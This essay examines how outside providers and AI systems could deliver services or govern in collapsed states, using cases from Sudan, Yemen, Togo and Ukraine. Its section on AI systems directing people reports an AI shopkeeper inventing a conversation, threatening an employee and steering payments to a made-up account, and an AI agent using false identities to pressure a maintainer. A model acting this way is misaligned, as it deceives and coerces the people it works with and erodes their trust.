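The RSF used Starlink to run its own operations and to make money. In Qanab al-Halawein, a village south-east of Khartoum, its men set up a dish in the square every morning, charged people to use it, and left in the evening with the takings. Elsewhere they charged the owners of internet cafés. Khattab Hamad, a digital rights activist and former telecoms engineer, told New Lines Magazine that the licence fee was 500,000 Sudanese pounds a year per café. The magazine converts this to $830, about an average month's salary, but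 at 3,000 pounds to the dollar it would be closer to $170.

That fee was a modest tax, since a café that charged Yaqoub's price could cover it by selling 500 hours of access a year, or about ten a week. But in early 2024 a café owner in another village said that RSF men came every day and took 150,000 pounds. At that rate, his café would have paid more than 100 times the licence fee in a year. In El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, a city official set the annual fee at 150,000 pounds, which is what the villager said he paid each day. These reports come from different times and places, and they suggest that the RSF regulated Starlink in some areas and took what it could in others.

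The RSF also increased people's need for Starlink. Zain, another phone company, had kept a network running in West Darfur, and people travelled there from other states to reactivate their banking apps. According to a Zain employee, the RSF authorities cut the network off completely in late 2025. Whatever their reason, people in West Darfur then had little choice but to use the Starlink dishes that the RSF could license.

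### The shutdown warning of 2024

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg published investigations into Starlink's use in Sudan and other places where it had no licence. Starlink then emailed customers to warn that it would soon shut down service in "unlicensed areas". Sudan's army had reportedly asked for devices in RSF territory to be shut down.

Hamad worked with aid groups and activists who urged Musk to keep the service running. He knew the RSF profited from it, but thought civilians gained more. SpaceX made no public announcement and let people go on using their dishes.

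The campaign succeeded even though Sudanese users had no money or votes to offer SpaceX, but it asked the company only to continue a service that people were already paying for. The campaigners also had a strong argument, because a shutdown would have cut civilians off from money, medical advice and news of safe routes. One women's organisation said it could not have rescued hundreds of women and their families without Starlink.

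Civilians' dependence protected Starlink here, much as it had protected Hormuud when al-Shabaab relaxed its ban on mobile money. An AI that paid wages in a collapsed city could survive in the same way, because aid workers would ask its operator to leave it on even if they didn't trust the AI or think it had any right to govern.

### Remote leverage and capture on the ground

In Ukraine, people abroad controlled Starlink through its settings. Russia occupied large parts of the country but could not take over the service there, and the whitelist stopped it from using terminals it already had. In Sudan, SpaceX could have disconnected dishes at any time but mostly didn't. RSF fighters had no control over the satellites, but they decided who could open a café and what the owner had to pay. This resembles al-Shabaab's capture of Hormuud, except that the RSF captured the people who resold the service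 rather than the company itself.

The same dish can be subject to both kinds of power. SpaceX could have closed an RSF-licensed café from California by disconnecting its dish, and an RSF fighter could have closed it by taking the dish away. Neither could easily take over the other's role, because the fighter could not reconnect a dish that SpaceX had disconnected and SpaceX could not protect a café owner who refused to pay the RSF.

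SpaceX's control over who used Starlink was also much cruder in Sudan than in Ukraine. Ukraine's whitelist worked because the government could tell SpaceX which terminals belonged to its side. In Sudan, people smuggled in the dishes, often with subscriptions bought abroad, and fighters and civilians shared connections. Sudan's government might have supplied a list, but it was fighting the RSF and would probably have left out civilians in RSF territory. To exclude only the RSF, SpaceX would have needed someone on the ground it could trust to tell fighters from civilians. An AI that wanted to punish individuals by cutting them off would face the same problem wherever people shared phones or accounts.

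SpaceX did not gain authority over civilians in either country. A family in Kyiv might lose its electricity because an interceptor was too slow to catch a drone, but SpaceX had not given the family any rules to follow. Ukrainians still took disputes to their own courts and blamed or supported their own president. Even if the limit had forced Ukraine to make concessions, its own government would have announced and enforced them. Most people in Darfur dealt with somebody like Yaqoub, who set the hourly price and decided who could pay half. If they felt grateful or cheated, they were more likely to credit or blame him than SpaceX.

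The RSF came closer to governing, because its annual licence was a rule about who could provide a service, and it could punish anyone who ignored that rule. But the evidence shows only that café owners paid the fees. People pay armed men for many reasons, so the payments are a weak sign of authority. In Tawila, outside El Fasher, some displaced people went online and then received threats from senders who accused them of communicating with the army. Such threats may frighten people into silence without making them accept anyone's rules.

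### Looking for substitutes

Ukraine is trying to reduce its dependence on SpaceX, but every alternative has drawbacks. Some units use HiSKY, an Israeli satellite provider, which also works over Russia. Ukraine used it in November 2026 to attack the bridge between Russia and Crimea. But HiSKY needs specialists present during a mission, so it suits attacks on a few valuable targets better than daily flights. Other units pass radio signals from drone to drone, which requires expensive equipment and delays the video. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas, and Russia can jam them more easily.

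European satellite services could not quickly replace Starlink either. OneWeb has far fewer satellites and more expensive terminals, and the EU does not expect its own network, IRIS², to be ready before 2029. Even where another service exists, switching is difficult because many Ukrainian drones are built to use Starlink, and units often have to send them back to the manufacturer to be modified.

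Some manufacturers have worked around the limit instead. On 1 December, Ptashka Drones introduced a strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just slow enough to stay connected. Nobody ordered the company to adapt, and SpaceX or Washington could make the drone useless by lowering the limit again. Wild Hornets' ground-launched interceptors were unaffected because they use stationary terminals, but the company began to reconsider a project to launch interceptors from the air, which would need fast-moving terminals.

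People in Sudan have fewer options. During the early blackout in Nyala, the capital of South Darfur, residents wrote letters and gave them to bus companies to deliver in other towns. Some travelled to a neighbouring state to make a call or collect a bank transfer. Mathilde Vu of the Norwegian Refugee Council told New Lines Magazine that aid organisations could probably find another way to communicate if they had to, but "your uncle in Khartoum will not go and buy a satellite phone."

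Starlink is a poor substitute for a phone network. It is expensive, it often isn't available at night, and callers have to speak in front of everyone else at the dish. Rebuilding the old networks in Darfur and Kordofan would cost millions of dollars. But the Zain employee said his company could restore its service in West Darfur the same day if the RSF authorities gave permission.

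## Food aid in Yemen and the problem of governing through local staff

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and drove out the internationally recognised government. They now rule most of the north, where most Yemenis live. For years the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, fed millions of people there without controlling the territory or seeing much of what happened in it. In 2019 WFP aimed to feed around 12 million people across Yemen, nearly half the population, at a cost of about $175 million a month, according to its *World Food Programme to consider suspension of aid in Houthi-controlled areas*.

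SpaceX could disconnect a Starlink dish in Darfur from California, but WFP needed drivers, storekeepers and the staff of local partner organisations to deliver food in Yemen. Most of them lived where the Houthis could arrest them. An AI in charge of food logistics would need the same kinds of people.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone (the principal) has to act through someone else (the agent) whose conduct the principal cannot fully see or control. The agent usually knows more about what is going on and may want something different. "Agent" here means a person or organisation, although software engineers also use the word for an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The PCC got round this problem by keeping records on its dealers and controlling the prisons where they expected to end up, whereas most employers can only fire people.

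Suppose a storekeeper at a food warehouse earns $300 a month more than he could earn elsewhere and expects to keep the job for 20 months. The job is then worth $6,000 to him. He could sell some of the sacks for $900, and he will lose the job if his employer finds out. Ignoring his conscience, he stays honest if

p × V > G

where p is the chance of detection, V is the value of the job and G is the gain from diversion. If the chance is 10 percent, stealing costs him $600 on average and pays him $900, so he steals. At 20 percent it costs him $1,200, so he stays honest. An employer can therefore buy honesty with more inspections, higher pay or longer contracts. Budget cuts have the opposite effect. If he expects to lose the job in five months anyway, it is worth only $1,500, and the employer would have to catch him more than 60 percent of the time.

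Now a local commander orders him to hand over the sacks and keeps all the proceeds. The storekeeper thinks that refusing carries a one in ten chance of jail, and he would give up $40,000 to avoid jail. He refuses only if

p × V > q × L

where q is the chance that the commander carries out the threat and L is what the storekeeper would lose. Refusing costs him $4,000 on average. Complying costs him $1,200 if the chance of detection is still 20 percent, so he hands over the sacks.

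If the employer could detect every theft, complying with the commander would cost the staff member the full $6,000, and he would refuse. But the commander could then double the chance of jail to 20 percent, which would raise the cost of refusing to $8,000. More inspection could not offset that, so to make him refuse, the employer would have to pay him over $400 a month more than he could earn elsewhere. The commander could then respond with a worse threat at almost no expense.

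These figures are invented, and nobody weighs the threat of prison so exactly. Some people refuse on principle, and others give in because they fear for their families. But whatever the figures, the most an employer can take away is the job, while a commander can take away a worker's freedom or life.

### Missing food in Sanaa

In 2018, after increasing reports that aid food was being sold in Sanaa, the World Food Programme (WFP) surveyed the people on its lists. That December, it announced that many of them had not been getting their rations. At least one local partner, which had ties to the Houthi education ministry, had committed fraud. Monitors photographed trucks taking food away from distribution centres. They also found false distribution records and local officials who manipulated the choice of recipients.

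WFP estimated that seven centres in the city had lost 1,200 tonnes in August and September. UN News' *The ‘abuse of food relief in Yemen’ must end now* (2019) puts this at about 1 percent of the food WFP provided nationally each month, or roughly half a percent of two months' supply. But the estimate covers only what monitors detected in one city, and a WFP spokesman said nobody knew how widespread the problem was. News reports said factions on both sides withheld food from groups they suspected of disloyalty, and gave it to fighters or sold it. Many poor families also sold part of their rations to pay for medicine or rent, so finding food aid in a market did not prove it had been stolen.

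WFP also had trouble punishing the partner it had caught, because the same organisation had helped feed three million people. The storekeeper's calculation assumes that an employer will fire anyone it catches. If the employer cannot manage without him, he has much less to lose from being caught. In Sanaa, WFP and its partner depended on each other, and WFP could only urge the Houthi authorities to investigate and dismiss those responsible.

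### The dispute over fingerprints

WFP wanted to register recipients by their fingerprints and irises. Staff would scan each person once, and software would compare the scans to find anyone who had registered twice. At a distribution centre, another scan would confirm that the person collecting a ration was the one on the list. This would stop officials from collecting food for people they had invented, but it could not establish who was poorest or stop a gunman from taking the food once the recipient was outside.

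Negotiations with the Houthis began in December 2017. Welsh (2019) reports in *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* that the Houthis argued Yemeni law did not allow WFP to control the data. This may have been a pretext, since the system would have made it harder to divert aid. But there were real grounds for concern about who holds such data, because people cannot change their fingerprints if someone misuses their records. Alan Gelb, an aid researcher, told Welsh that Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh feared their records might reach the authorities in Myanmar.

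WFP also wanted to choose the recipients independently. Deciding who gets food is part of governing, so the Houthis had reason to see the request as a rival claim to authority, even though WFP meant only to find the hungriest people. When Houthi officials filled the lists, they took control of whom WFP served, much as al-Shabaab briefly took control of what Hormuud sold.

The Houthis seem to have had a principal-agent problem of their own. WFP said in 2019 that some Houthi leaders were working closely with it while others broke their assurances. The leadership may have been unable to control all its officials, or it may have found the confusion useful.

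### Withholding food from Sanaa

In June 2019, WFP stopped distributing food in Sanaa city. *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* says the suspension affected 850,000 people, though programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers continued. WFP said it would resume distribution immediately if the Houthis agreed to independent selection and biometric registration.

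On 3 August, the Houthi authorities signed a document setting out both sides' obligations, and WFP (2019) announced that distributions would restart after the Eid al-Adha holiday. WFP's leverage was weaker than this agreement suggests. Eight months after the suspension, biometric registration was still not running in Houthi areas, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*. WFP also made concessions about who would hold the data. Biometric Update reported in 2021 that the registration devices would stay offline and that WFP would store the data in a joint server room in Yemen.

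According to an internal audit by WFP (2022), a biometric pilot in the north had registered about 60,000 people by June 2021. WFP wanted to extend it to 9.6 million, but the Houthis had not approved the plan by May 2022. WFP had biometric records for 2.3 million people, mainly in the south. Even there, the recognised government told local authorities in December 2021 to stop permitting biometric registration, so the Houthis were not alone in resisting outsiders' databases.

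The suspension probably failed to change more because the people making the decisions did not go hungry. Elizabeth Dickinson, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Welsh that civilians lost out both before and after it. Diversion had kept food from many of the neediest people, and then the suspension stopped their neighbours' rations too. Gelb said that if half the food reaches the right people, a donor who cuts it off hurts them, but continuing means accepting that others steal the rest.

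### The pause of December 2023

Four years later, WFP paused general food distribution across the Houthi-held north. It was short of money, and it said that nearly a year of talks had produced no agreement to cut the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. Food stocks had almost run out, and restarting supplies could take four months even with an immediate agreement. Twenty-two humanitarian organisations expressed deep concern in a statement published by the International Rescue Committee (2023).

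Independent evaluators reporting to the board of WFP (2025) found that the pause worsened severe food deprivation. A single emergency distribution in two governorates in May 2024 noticeably reduced food insecurity among the households it reached. This is strong evidence that recipients depended on the aid. But the evaluators also found that many years of aid had made recipients feel entitled to it. People who feel they are owed a ration may complain when it stops, but they have little reason to obey whoever sends it.

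The Houthis reached a general agreement with WFP on the smaller number that December. They then let WFP test a new way of choosing recipients, using names and personal details instead of fingerprints. A second internal audit, by WFP (2025), reports that the test went well in three districts and that food aid resumed in August 2024. WFP hoped to cover all 221 districts in the north within another year, but stopped after Houthi authorities detained more staff, one employee died in custody, the United States issued a stop order and funding shrank. The pause therefore led to a new list for three districts, though it is uncertain how much of that was due to leverage, because WFP could not have paid for the old programme anyway.

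Local resistance could limit the effect of a decision even without Houthi involvement. In 2024, WFP set out to cut its lists in government-held areas from 3.6 million people to 2.5 million. After a backlash from communities and several governorates, 3.4 million people remained on the lists.

### Arrests and withdrawal

In June 2024, Houthi security forces detained 13 UN staff, one of them from the World Food Programme (WFP). In January 2025 they detained eight more, seven of them from WFP, and a WFP employee died in detention the following month. Arrests surged after Israeli air strikes killed the Houthi prime minister and other senior officials in August 2025. The Standard's *World Food Programme terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* reports that WFP stopped work in Houthi areas late that month, after the Houthis detained 38 employees in raids.

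By January 2026 the Houthis held 69 UN staff, all Yemeni citizens, according to The National's *UN's food agency ends all staff contracts in Houthi-held Yemen* (2026). Families and colleagues often did not know where the detainees were. The Houthis accused the detainees of spying but offered no evidence, and the UN rejected the charge. WFP has since welcomed the release of one of its staff.

WFP, which had already withdrawn its international staff, decided to end the contracts of all 365 of its remaining employees in the north by the end of March. Officials blamed a lack of money as well as the danger. The area accounts for around 70 percent of Yemen's humanitarian needs, according to AP's *UN food agency is shutting down operations in rebel-held northern Yemen* (2026). Slodkowski's *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (2026) reports that Houthi fighters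 seized the Red Sea coast in September 2026 and more than 120,000 people fled their homes. WFP said it was expanding its response, but fighting and blocked roads have cut off aid to 800,000 people in the city of Taiz and other areas.

The storekeeper's calculation fits this history fairly well. WFP found fraud in 2018 by checking more closely, and it kept trying to raise the chance of detection. The Houthis could stop the checks and lock up the people who did them. Local jobs also became less valuable because the Houthis made them dangerous and donors cut budgets. By April 2025, WFP had already cut its northern workforce by 40 percent.

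### What an AI employer would change

Checking where aid goes is slow and expensive for human staff. WFP's plan to make sure aid reached the right people in Yemen cost $24.4 million, or about 6 percent of its expected operating costs for 2024. That year, outside monitors made around 10,100 visits, 73 percent of their planned number, and WFP's own staff made about 2,050, 59 percent of theirs. The auditors could not match 16 percent of the recorded surveys to a site. At the end of the year, 52,650 complaints and queries were still open, including 15,000 high-priority ones that were more than 90 days old.

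An AI could read every complaint on the day it arrived and compare it with delivery records from the same warehouse. It could also phone far more people than WFP, which made 26,448 calls in 2024 to check that recipients had got their full rations, about one for every 325 people it assisted. If calls cost next to nothing, a dishonest storekeeper would risk being reported by any household on his list that owned a phone.

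Identical copies of an AI could also replace many of the supervisors between headquarters and the warehouse. Somebody has to check the honesty of each human supervisor. A copy would have no relatives to put on the payroll or for a commander to threaten, and headquarters would not have to win its loyalty to a foreign employer. However, a forged document that fooled one copy would probably fool all of them.

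These advantages depend on the AI getting true information. If an official invents 200 families and signs 200 receipts for them, an AI that compares the list with the receipts will find that they match. It needs evidence that the official does not control, and the Houthis limited such evidence. They barred biometrics and restricted devices with GPS, so WFP had to build a separate tracking system that worked without GPS. They allowed only high-security laptops at distribution points. Phone calls avoid some of these limits, but a mother who fears the local official may say that her ration arrived when it did not. The evaluators concluded that hotlines and remote surveys could not fully replace meeting people face to face.

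Constant monitoring could also put workers in danger. An AI that asked its storekeepers for photographs, locations and names every hour would look even more like a foreign intelligence service than WFP did, and an armed group could arrest whoever held the phone used to send that information.

The AI could do little for that person. It might keep paying the family or hide the names of its staff, but it could not post a guard or get anyone out of jail. Even with the UN's diplomatic backing, WFP could not protect its people. The evaluators also faulted WFP for doing too little to look after its local partners, who often had to negotiate access with the authorities themselves. An AI that left such negotiations to its intermediaries would give them much of the power to decide where food went.

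The same lack of control might protect residents from a misaligned AI. A storekeeper who can divert flour without the AI noticing can also feed a family that the AI has ordered him to cut off. But this protection would weaken if the AI made a deal with the local commander, because the commander could then jail staff who disobeyed it.

### AI systems that have directed people

AI systems have so far directed people only on a small scale. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose and priced the stock, and could have Andon Labs' staff fill the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts.

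The workers in this trial were reliable, but the AI, Claude, made up a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also told some customers to send money to an account it had invented. Workers in a collapsed city who received instructions like these would have to guess which to follow, and might soon start making the decisions themselves.

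In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer versions of Claude ran the business better but still made poor managerial decisions. After someone reported shoplifting, the AI offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The Wall Street Journal tried a similar system in its newsroom, and reporters used forged documents from a board of directors to get it to give away its stock. The reporters were playing a game, and an official who wanted to steal food would have a much stronger motive to forge documents.

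In 2026, Andon Labs let an AI run a shop in San Francisco. The AI advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose staff, but Andon Labs remained the legal employer, so workers could turn to the company or the courts if the AI treated them badly. The experiment therefore shows that people will take a job from an AI when humans are legally responsible for the contract. Storekeepers in a failed state might have no such protection.

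An AI may also try to deceive or persuade people it does not employ into helping it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used false identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal does not show how often such pressure would work. A storekeeper who lived on wages from the AI would find it harder to refuse, though he would still have less to fear from the AI than from the commander.

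## Togo's cash payments and other AI services in fragile states

In late 2020, the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used machine learning to choose which of its rural poor would receive emergency cash through a scheme called Novissi. It paid them by phone, so it didn't need drivers and storekeepers as the World Food Programme did in Yemen. Togo is not a failed state, but it had no up-to-date record of who was poor, and failed states tend to lack one too.

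Togo's Novissi payments began in April 2020, when a Covid lockdown stopped many people from working. The last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth, so the government used a voter roll from late 2019. In and around the capital, Lomé, anyone who had registered to vote as an informal worker, such as a hairdresser or taxi driver, could claim by phone. The government paid about 510,000 people there without using machine learning. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by the research network J-PAL, puts the total for all phases at roughly 820,000 people. A machine-learning algorithm helped select about 138,500 of them, or one in six.

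### From satellite images to a payment

The government next wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, using $4 million from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) designed a method for this, which they describe and evaluate in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

An existing model, trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries, had used satellite images to estimate the wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo. Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates for each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, weighting each square by its population. The government then limited the scheme to the 100 poorest cantons.

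To find the poorest people within those cantons, the researchers used phone records. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people who seemed to live there. From 8,915 usable interviews, the researchers estimated each respondent's daily consumption. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of who had called or paid whom, when, and through which mast, but not what anyone said. An algorithm learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then estimated the consumption of every subscriber in the country. Much of its accuracy came from where people made their calls. Predictions based on location alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey estimates, compared with 0.41 for those based on all the phone data.

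A farmer who wanted to claim dialled a short code on a basic phone and entered her voter ID. She qualified if she was registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons and the algorithm put her consumption below $1.25 a day. The budget determined that cut-off, because it covered only 29 percent of the people who registered. For five months, women received about $15.50 a month and men about $13 by mobile money. No local official drew up the list, so none could fill it with invented families, as Houthi officials could in Yemen.

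### How well the algorithm found the poor

Aiken and colleagues compared methods partly by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen person who isn't poor. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. In the 100 cantons, the phone-based algorithm scored 0.70. Choosing people by prefecture, a larger district, scored 0.64, and by canton 0.59.

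In a group of 1,000 rural phone users, the scheme could pay 290, enough to cover the poorest 29 percent. The algorithm would pay about 136 of that poorest group and 154 people who were better off. Choosing by prefecture would reach about 113 of the poorest group, choosing by canton about 96, and a lottery about 84. The algorithm would therefore do better than the methods the government was considering, but it would still miss 53 percent of the poorest group.

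In the study, the algorithm made 4 to 21 percent fewer errors of exclusion than geographical targeting. The 4 percent figure comes from a simulated nationwide scheme, where knowing someone's canton was more informative. In the same simulation, the algorithm made 9 to 35 percent more of these errors than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

The rural results also depend on an imperfect measure of poverty. Interviewers could not measure consumption by phone, so Aiken and colleagues estimated it from 12 facts about each household and its possessions. Their formula explained about 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explained only 17 percent. They were therefore testing an algorithm they had designed themselves against another estimate of poverty.

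The algorithm also went out of date quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, which removed most of the advantage over geographical targeting. For a system like this to keep working in a failed state, somebody would have to keep interviewing people.

### People the scheme missed

The algorithm never assessed many people. Only 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. People could borrow a phone if they had their own SIM card, but 27 percent of registrations came from SIM cards that did not match any record in the phone data. About 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If the poorest people registered at those rates and the algorithm identified 47 percent of those registered as poor, only about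 one in seven of the poorest received anything. This estimate is rough because the obstacles overlap and poorer people may have had more trouble with them.

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the algorithm treated some groups worse than others. It did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and they found no significant bias against any ethnic or religious group. But they could check only households with phone records, and even a fair algorithm could not help women who had no phone.

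Payments also had modest effects on the people who received them. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a randomised trial in which 27,673 of 49,083 eligible people got monthly payments straight away and the rest got the same total later as a lump sum. Food security among those paid first rose by 0.064 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to just below the 53rd. Mental health improved by a similar amount. These results do not suggest that most recipients would have been in serious trouble without the money.

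The researchers also tried to detect these improvements from phone records alone, but could not do so reliably. An AI with no other information might pay people for months without knowing whether they were eating better.

### What Togo kept and where the method went next

The World Economic Forum's *How Togo is charting its digital inclusion journey through innovative solutions* (2023) reported that Togo was using AI to build a register for continuously assessing households' needs. But for its next large cash programme, which began in December 2025, Togo chose recipients in a more traditional way. A government agency selected them from census data and confirmed the choices through field checks in more than 1,700 villages, according to Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025).

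Togo still sends the money by phone. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) credits Novissi with creating 170,278 mobile money accounts by January 2021, and J-PAL says the Novissi platform is now a central part of a $29 million World Bank project. So Togo kept the payment system and, for this programme at least, seems to have replaced the algorithm once it had better data. Officials could replace the algorithm easily because they had another way to produce the list it provided.

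GiveDirectly and several governments have used similar methods elsewhere. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the state is weak and armed groups control parts of the east, a government-led programme paid about 280,000 people, and GiveDirectly's digital tools supported payments to about 50,000 of them. In Nigeria, poverty maps helped decide which areas would get emergency transfers for a million people. A 2025 GiveDirectly pilot in Mzuzu, a city in Malawi, reached 12,800 households. Digital targeting there cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half and lowered operating costs by 40 percent. Malawi is poor but not a failed state, and those figures don't show whether the money went to the right people.

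*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* describes a trial in Bangladesh, also not a failed state, that did measure accuracy. Researchers chose 22,000 of 106,000 listed households for $300 payments, and compared phone records with surveys and with nominations by neighbours. Surveys were the most accurate, but phone records were better value when a programme had to screen very many people. In a later version of the paper, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) estimate that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes.

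Researchers have also tried the method on data from Afghanistan. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that an algorithm using one operator's phone records identified the poorest households with an AUC of 0.68, close to the 0.73 for a survey of possessions. Combining phone and survey data raised the AUC to 0.78. The Afghan study tested the method on an existing government programme, and its results were not used to decide who got paid. But it suggests that anyone who controlled a phone company in a country at war, including an armed group, could use its records to make a rough list of the poor.

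### Ukraine's government assistant

Ukraine, which is not a failed state, lets people deal with an AI directly. Its Diia app and website serve more than 24 million people, and in September 2025 the digital ministry added an assistant, Diia.AI. The President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025) called it the first in the world to provide government services. Users describe what they need in ordinary language, and the assistant looks up official records and can issue an income certificate during the conversation, according to Biometric Update's *Ukraine expands Diia.AI with voice-based access to government services*. The phone version, announced in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), arrived in May 2026 and handles residence certificates and traffic fines.

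The number of users has grown quickly, though the government's figures are hard to compare. Soon after the launch, more than 35,000 people had used the website's assistant but generated only a little over 1,000 certificates, according to dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) gives the ministry's figure for the phone version. Roman Kyslyi, the government's chief AI officer, later put the number of people served at more than 6.5 million, RBC-Ukraine reported. In November, the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, wrote in an RBC-Ukraine column that the assistant had helped 3.7 million people in 100 days. None of these figures measures how often the assistant made mistakes. They are also weak evidence of dependence, because people can use Diia's menus and forms instead.

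The ministry owns Diia.AI, which the Ukrainian company Kitsoft helped build, but the assistant runs on Google's Gemini model, according to Dovhaniuk's *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*. Google could therefore presumably disrupt it from abroad, as someone disrupted Ukraine's drones by slowing Starshield. Gemini would be easier to replace than a satellite network, since Ukraine could buy another company's model. The ministry is also developing a national language model with Kyivstar, a phone company.

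So far, the assistant has little freedom to act alone. Kyslyi says that AI agents have no legal rights, so they cannot make decisions without a person's knowledge. The assistant may collect the papers a parent needs to enrol a child in nursery school, but the parent signs or confirms the final step. It can tell a driver about a fine, but the driver pays it.

The ministry plans to loosen this a little. Kyslyi described a future service letting users tell the assistant to pay small fines automatically, such as those up to 200 hryvnias. According to InternetUA, the ministry also wants the app, by the end of 2026, to start checking state records and suggesting benefits that people haven't asked about. Ferchuk said there were no plans to hold elections through the app.

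### Who gets the credit

A provider can gain performance legitimacy only if people know who delivered the results. With Novissi, this was hard to tell. The farmer received a transfer through her phone company, under a government scheme, with money from a foreign charity. Researchers at American and German universities had developed the method used to select her. She might have credited the government or the charity, but she had little reason to credit an algorithm. Someone who gets a certificate from Diia.AI at least knows that an AI was involved, but the Ukrainian state issues the document, which is useful only because the state backs it.

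A study of wartime Syria suggests that credit is especially hard to win where armed groups compete. *Winning Hearts and Minds for Rebel Rulers* (Carnegie, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examined how foreign aid affected opinions of opposition councils, which ran local services in areas the government had lost. Aid improved opinions of the councils where nobody was contesting military control, but not where rebel groups were fighting each other.

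Carnegie and colleagues, who also interviewed residents of Aleppo and the town of Saraqeb, give three reasons. Governors lose credibility if they cannot protect people. They face competitors who offer rival services. And in a dangerous place with many providers, delivering a service and getting credit for it are both hard.

An AI could deal with part of the attribution problem by naming itself in every payment message. But it still could not protect anyone from shelling, and aid agencies or militias might offer similar help. If one armed group then took control of the city, residents might start crediting that group with payments the AI had already been making.

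The Taliban's courts seem to contradict the Syrian result, because they won support even in districts outside the Taliban's authority. One possible explanation is that people can easily tell who runs a court. A farmer who wins a land case knows who ruled in his favour and that he may need the same people to enforce the ruling. It is harder for him to know who paid for a bag of flour or a repaired pipe. The Taliban could also use force, and the councils had much less control over the fighting around them. If the courts won support because people knew whom to credit, an AI that settled disputes would get credit more easily than one that only sent money.

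A companion study of data from 27 rebel-held Syrian communities between 2014 and 2016 found that aid improved opinions of governing bodies rooted in their communities but harmed opinions of those that residents considered illegitimate, according to the Feinstein International Center's *Impact of foreign aid on rebel governance in Syria*. A remote AI could easily fall into the second group. Both studies measure opinion, though, and people may dislike a provider but still obey it because they need its money.

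### Who can overrule the system

None of these AI systems makes decisions on its own authority. In Togo, the government decided that the scheme should serve the poorest people in 100 cantons, and the budget determined the cut-off. The algorithm ranked people within those limits, and its ranking determined whether a particular farmer got paid. She would have struggled to dispute the result, because her score depended on hundreds of details of how she used her phone. By the test in the first section, the algorithm did a small part of a governor's work without having any authority.

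Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, argues that an AI system can affect people's lives without making final decisions. A ranking can determine which road gets repaired first, and an automated warning can delay a salary. She is most worried about governments under strain, where officials may be entitled to overrule an AI but lack the staff, records or internet connection to do it. She wants contracts to specify who can pause or reverse the system's decisions and how it should run when data or connections fail. She thinks governments should demand these terms before they buy, because they lose their leverage once the system is part of payroll or emergency response.

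Togo's experience suggests that governments do not always lose it, since the country could go back to censuses and village checks. But it did so in peacetime, with staff who could visit 1,700 villages. Aqrawi-Whitcomb's main example, the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, is much more like the city in the first section. The region runs a digital payroll for more than 800,000 people, and 809 drones and missiles hit it between February and April 2026. She asks what would happen if the region added AI to that payroll. Its officials would still be formally in charge, but if a strike cut their connection on payday, they might be unable to correct a mistake before people went unpaid.

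## Machine rulings in marketplaces, courts and arbitration

Togo's algorithm decided who got paid, but it didn't judge disputes between people, where a ruling often leaves one side worse off. Judging disputes helped the Taliban move into governing, so it matters whether people would take their disputes to a machine and obey its ruling.

Online marketplaces already settle very large numbers of disputes, and software handles much of the work. If a phone arrives with a cracked screen, for example, the marketplace decides whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss. Courts and professional arbitrators delegate much less to machines.

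### How a marketplace enforces its rulings

Suppose a buyer pays $60 for a second-hand phone. The details vary between sites, but a dispute might go as follows.

Both people accepted the marketplace's rules when they opened their accounts, before the dispute began. A seller who expects to lose cannot stop the case by refusing to take part.

The buyer pays the marketplace, which holds the $60 for a few days before passing it on. If the buyer reports a cracked screen in that time, the marketplace keeps holding the money and asks the seller to reply. He may offer a refund. If the two can't agree, software or an employee decides after reviewing the photographs, the delivery record and both people's past behaviour.

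If the buyer wins, the marketplace refunds the $60 without having to find or persuade the seller. This works even if the seller doesn't plan to use the site again, but only up to the amount the marketplace is holding.

Once the seller has withdrawn the money, the marketplace has to rely on exclusion. It can tell him to repay the $60 and close his account if he refuses. If he earns $40 a month on the site and expects to sell there for ten more months, his account is worth $400 to him. He would repay $60 to keep it, but he would give it up rather than pay $1,000. If he could open a new account in his cousin's name and win back customers' trust within two months, losing the old one would cost him only $80. He would still repay $60, but he would not repay $100. Exclusion is a stronger threat when accounts are hard to replace and when the seller has nowhere else to sell.

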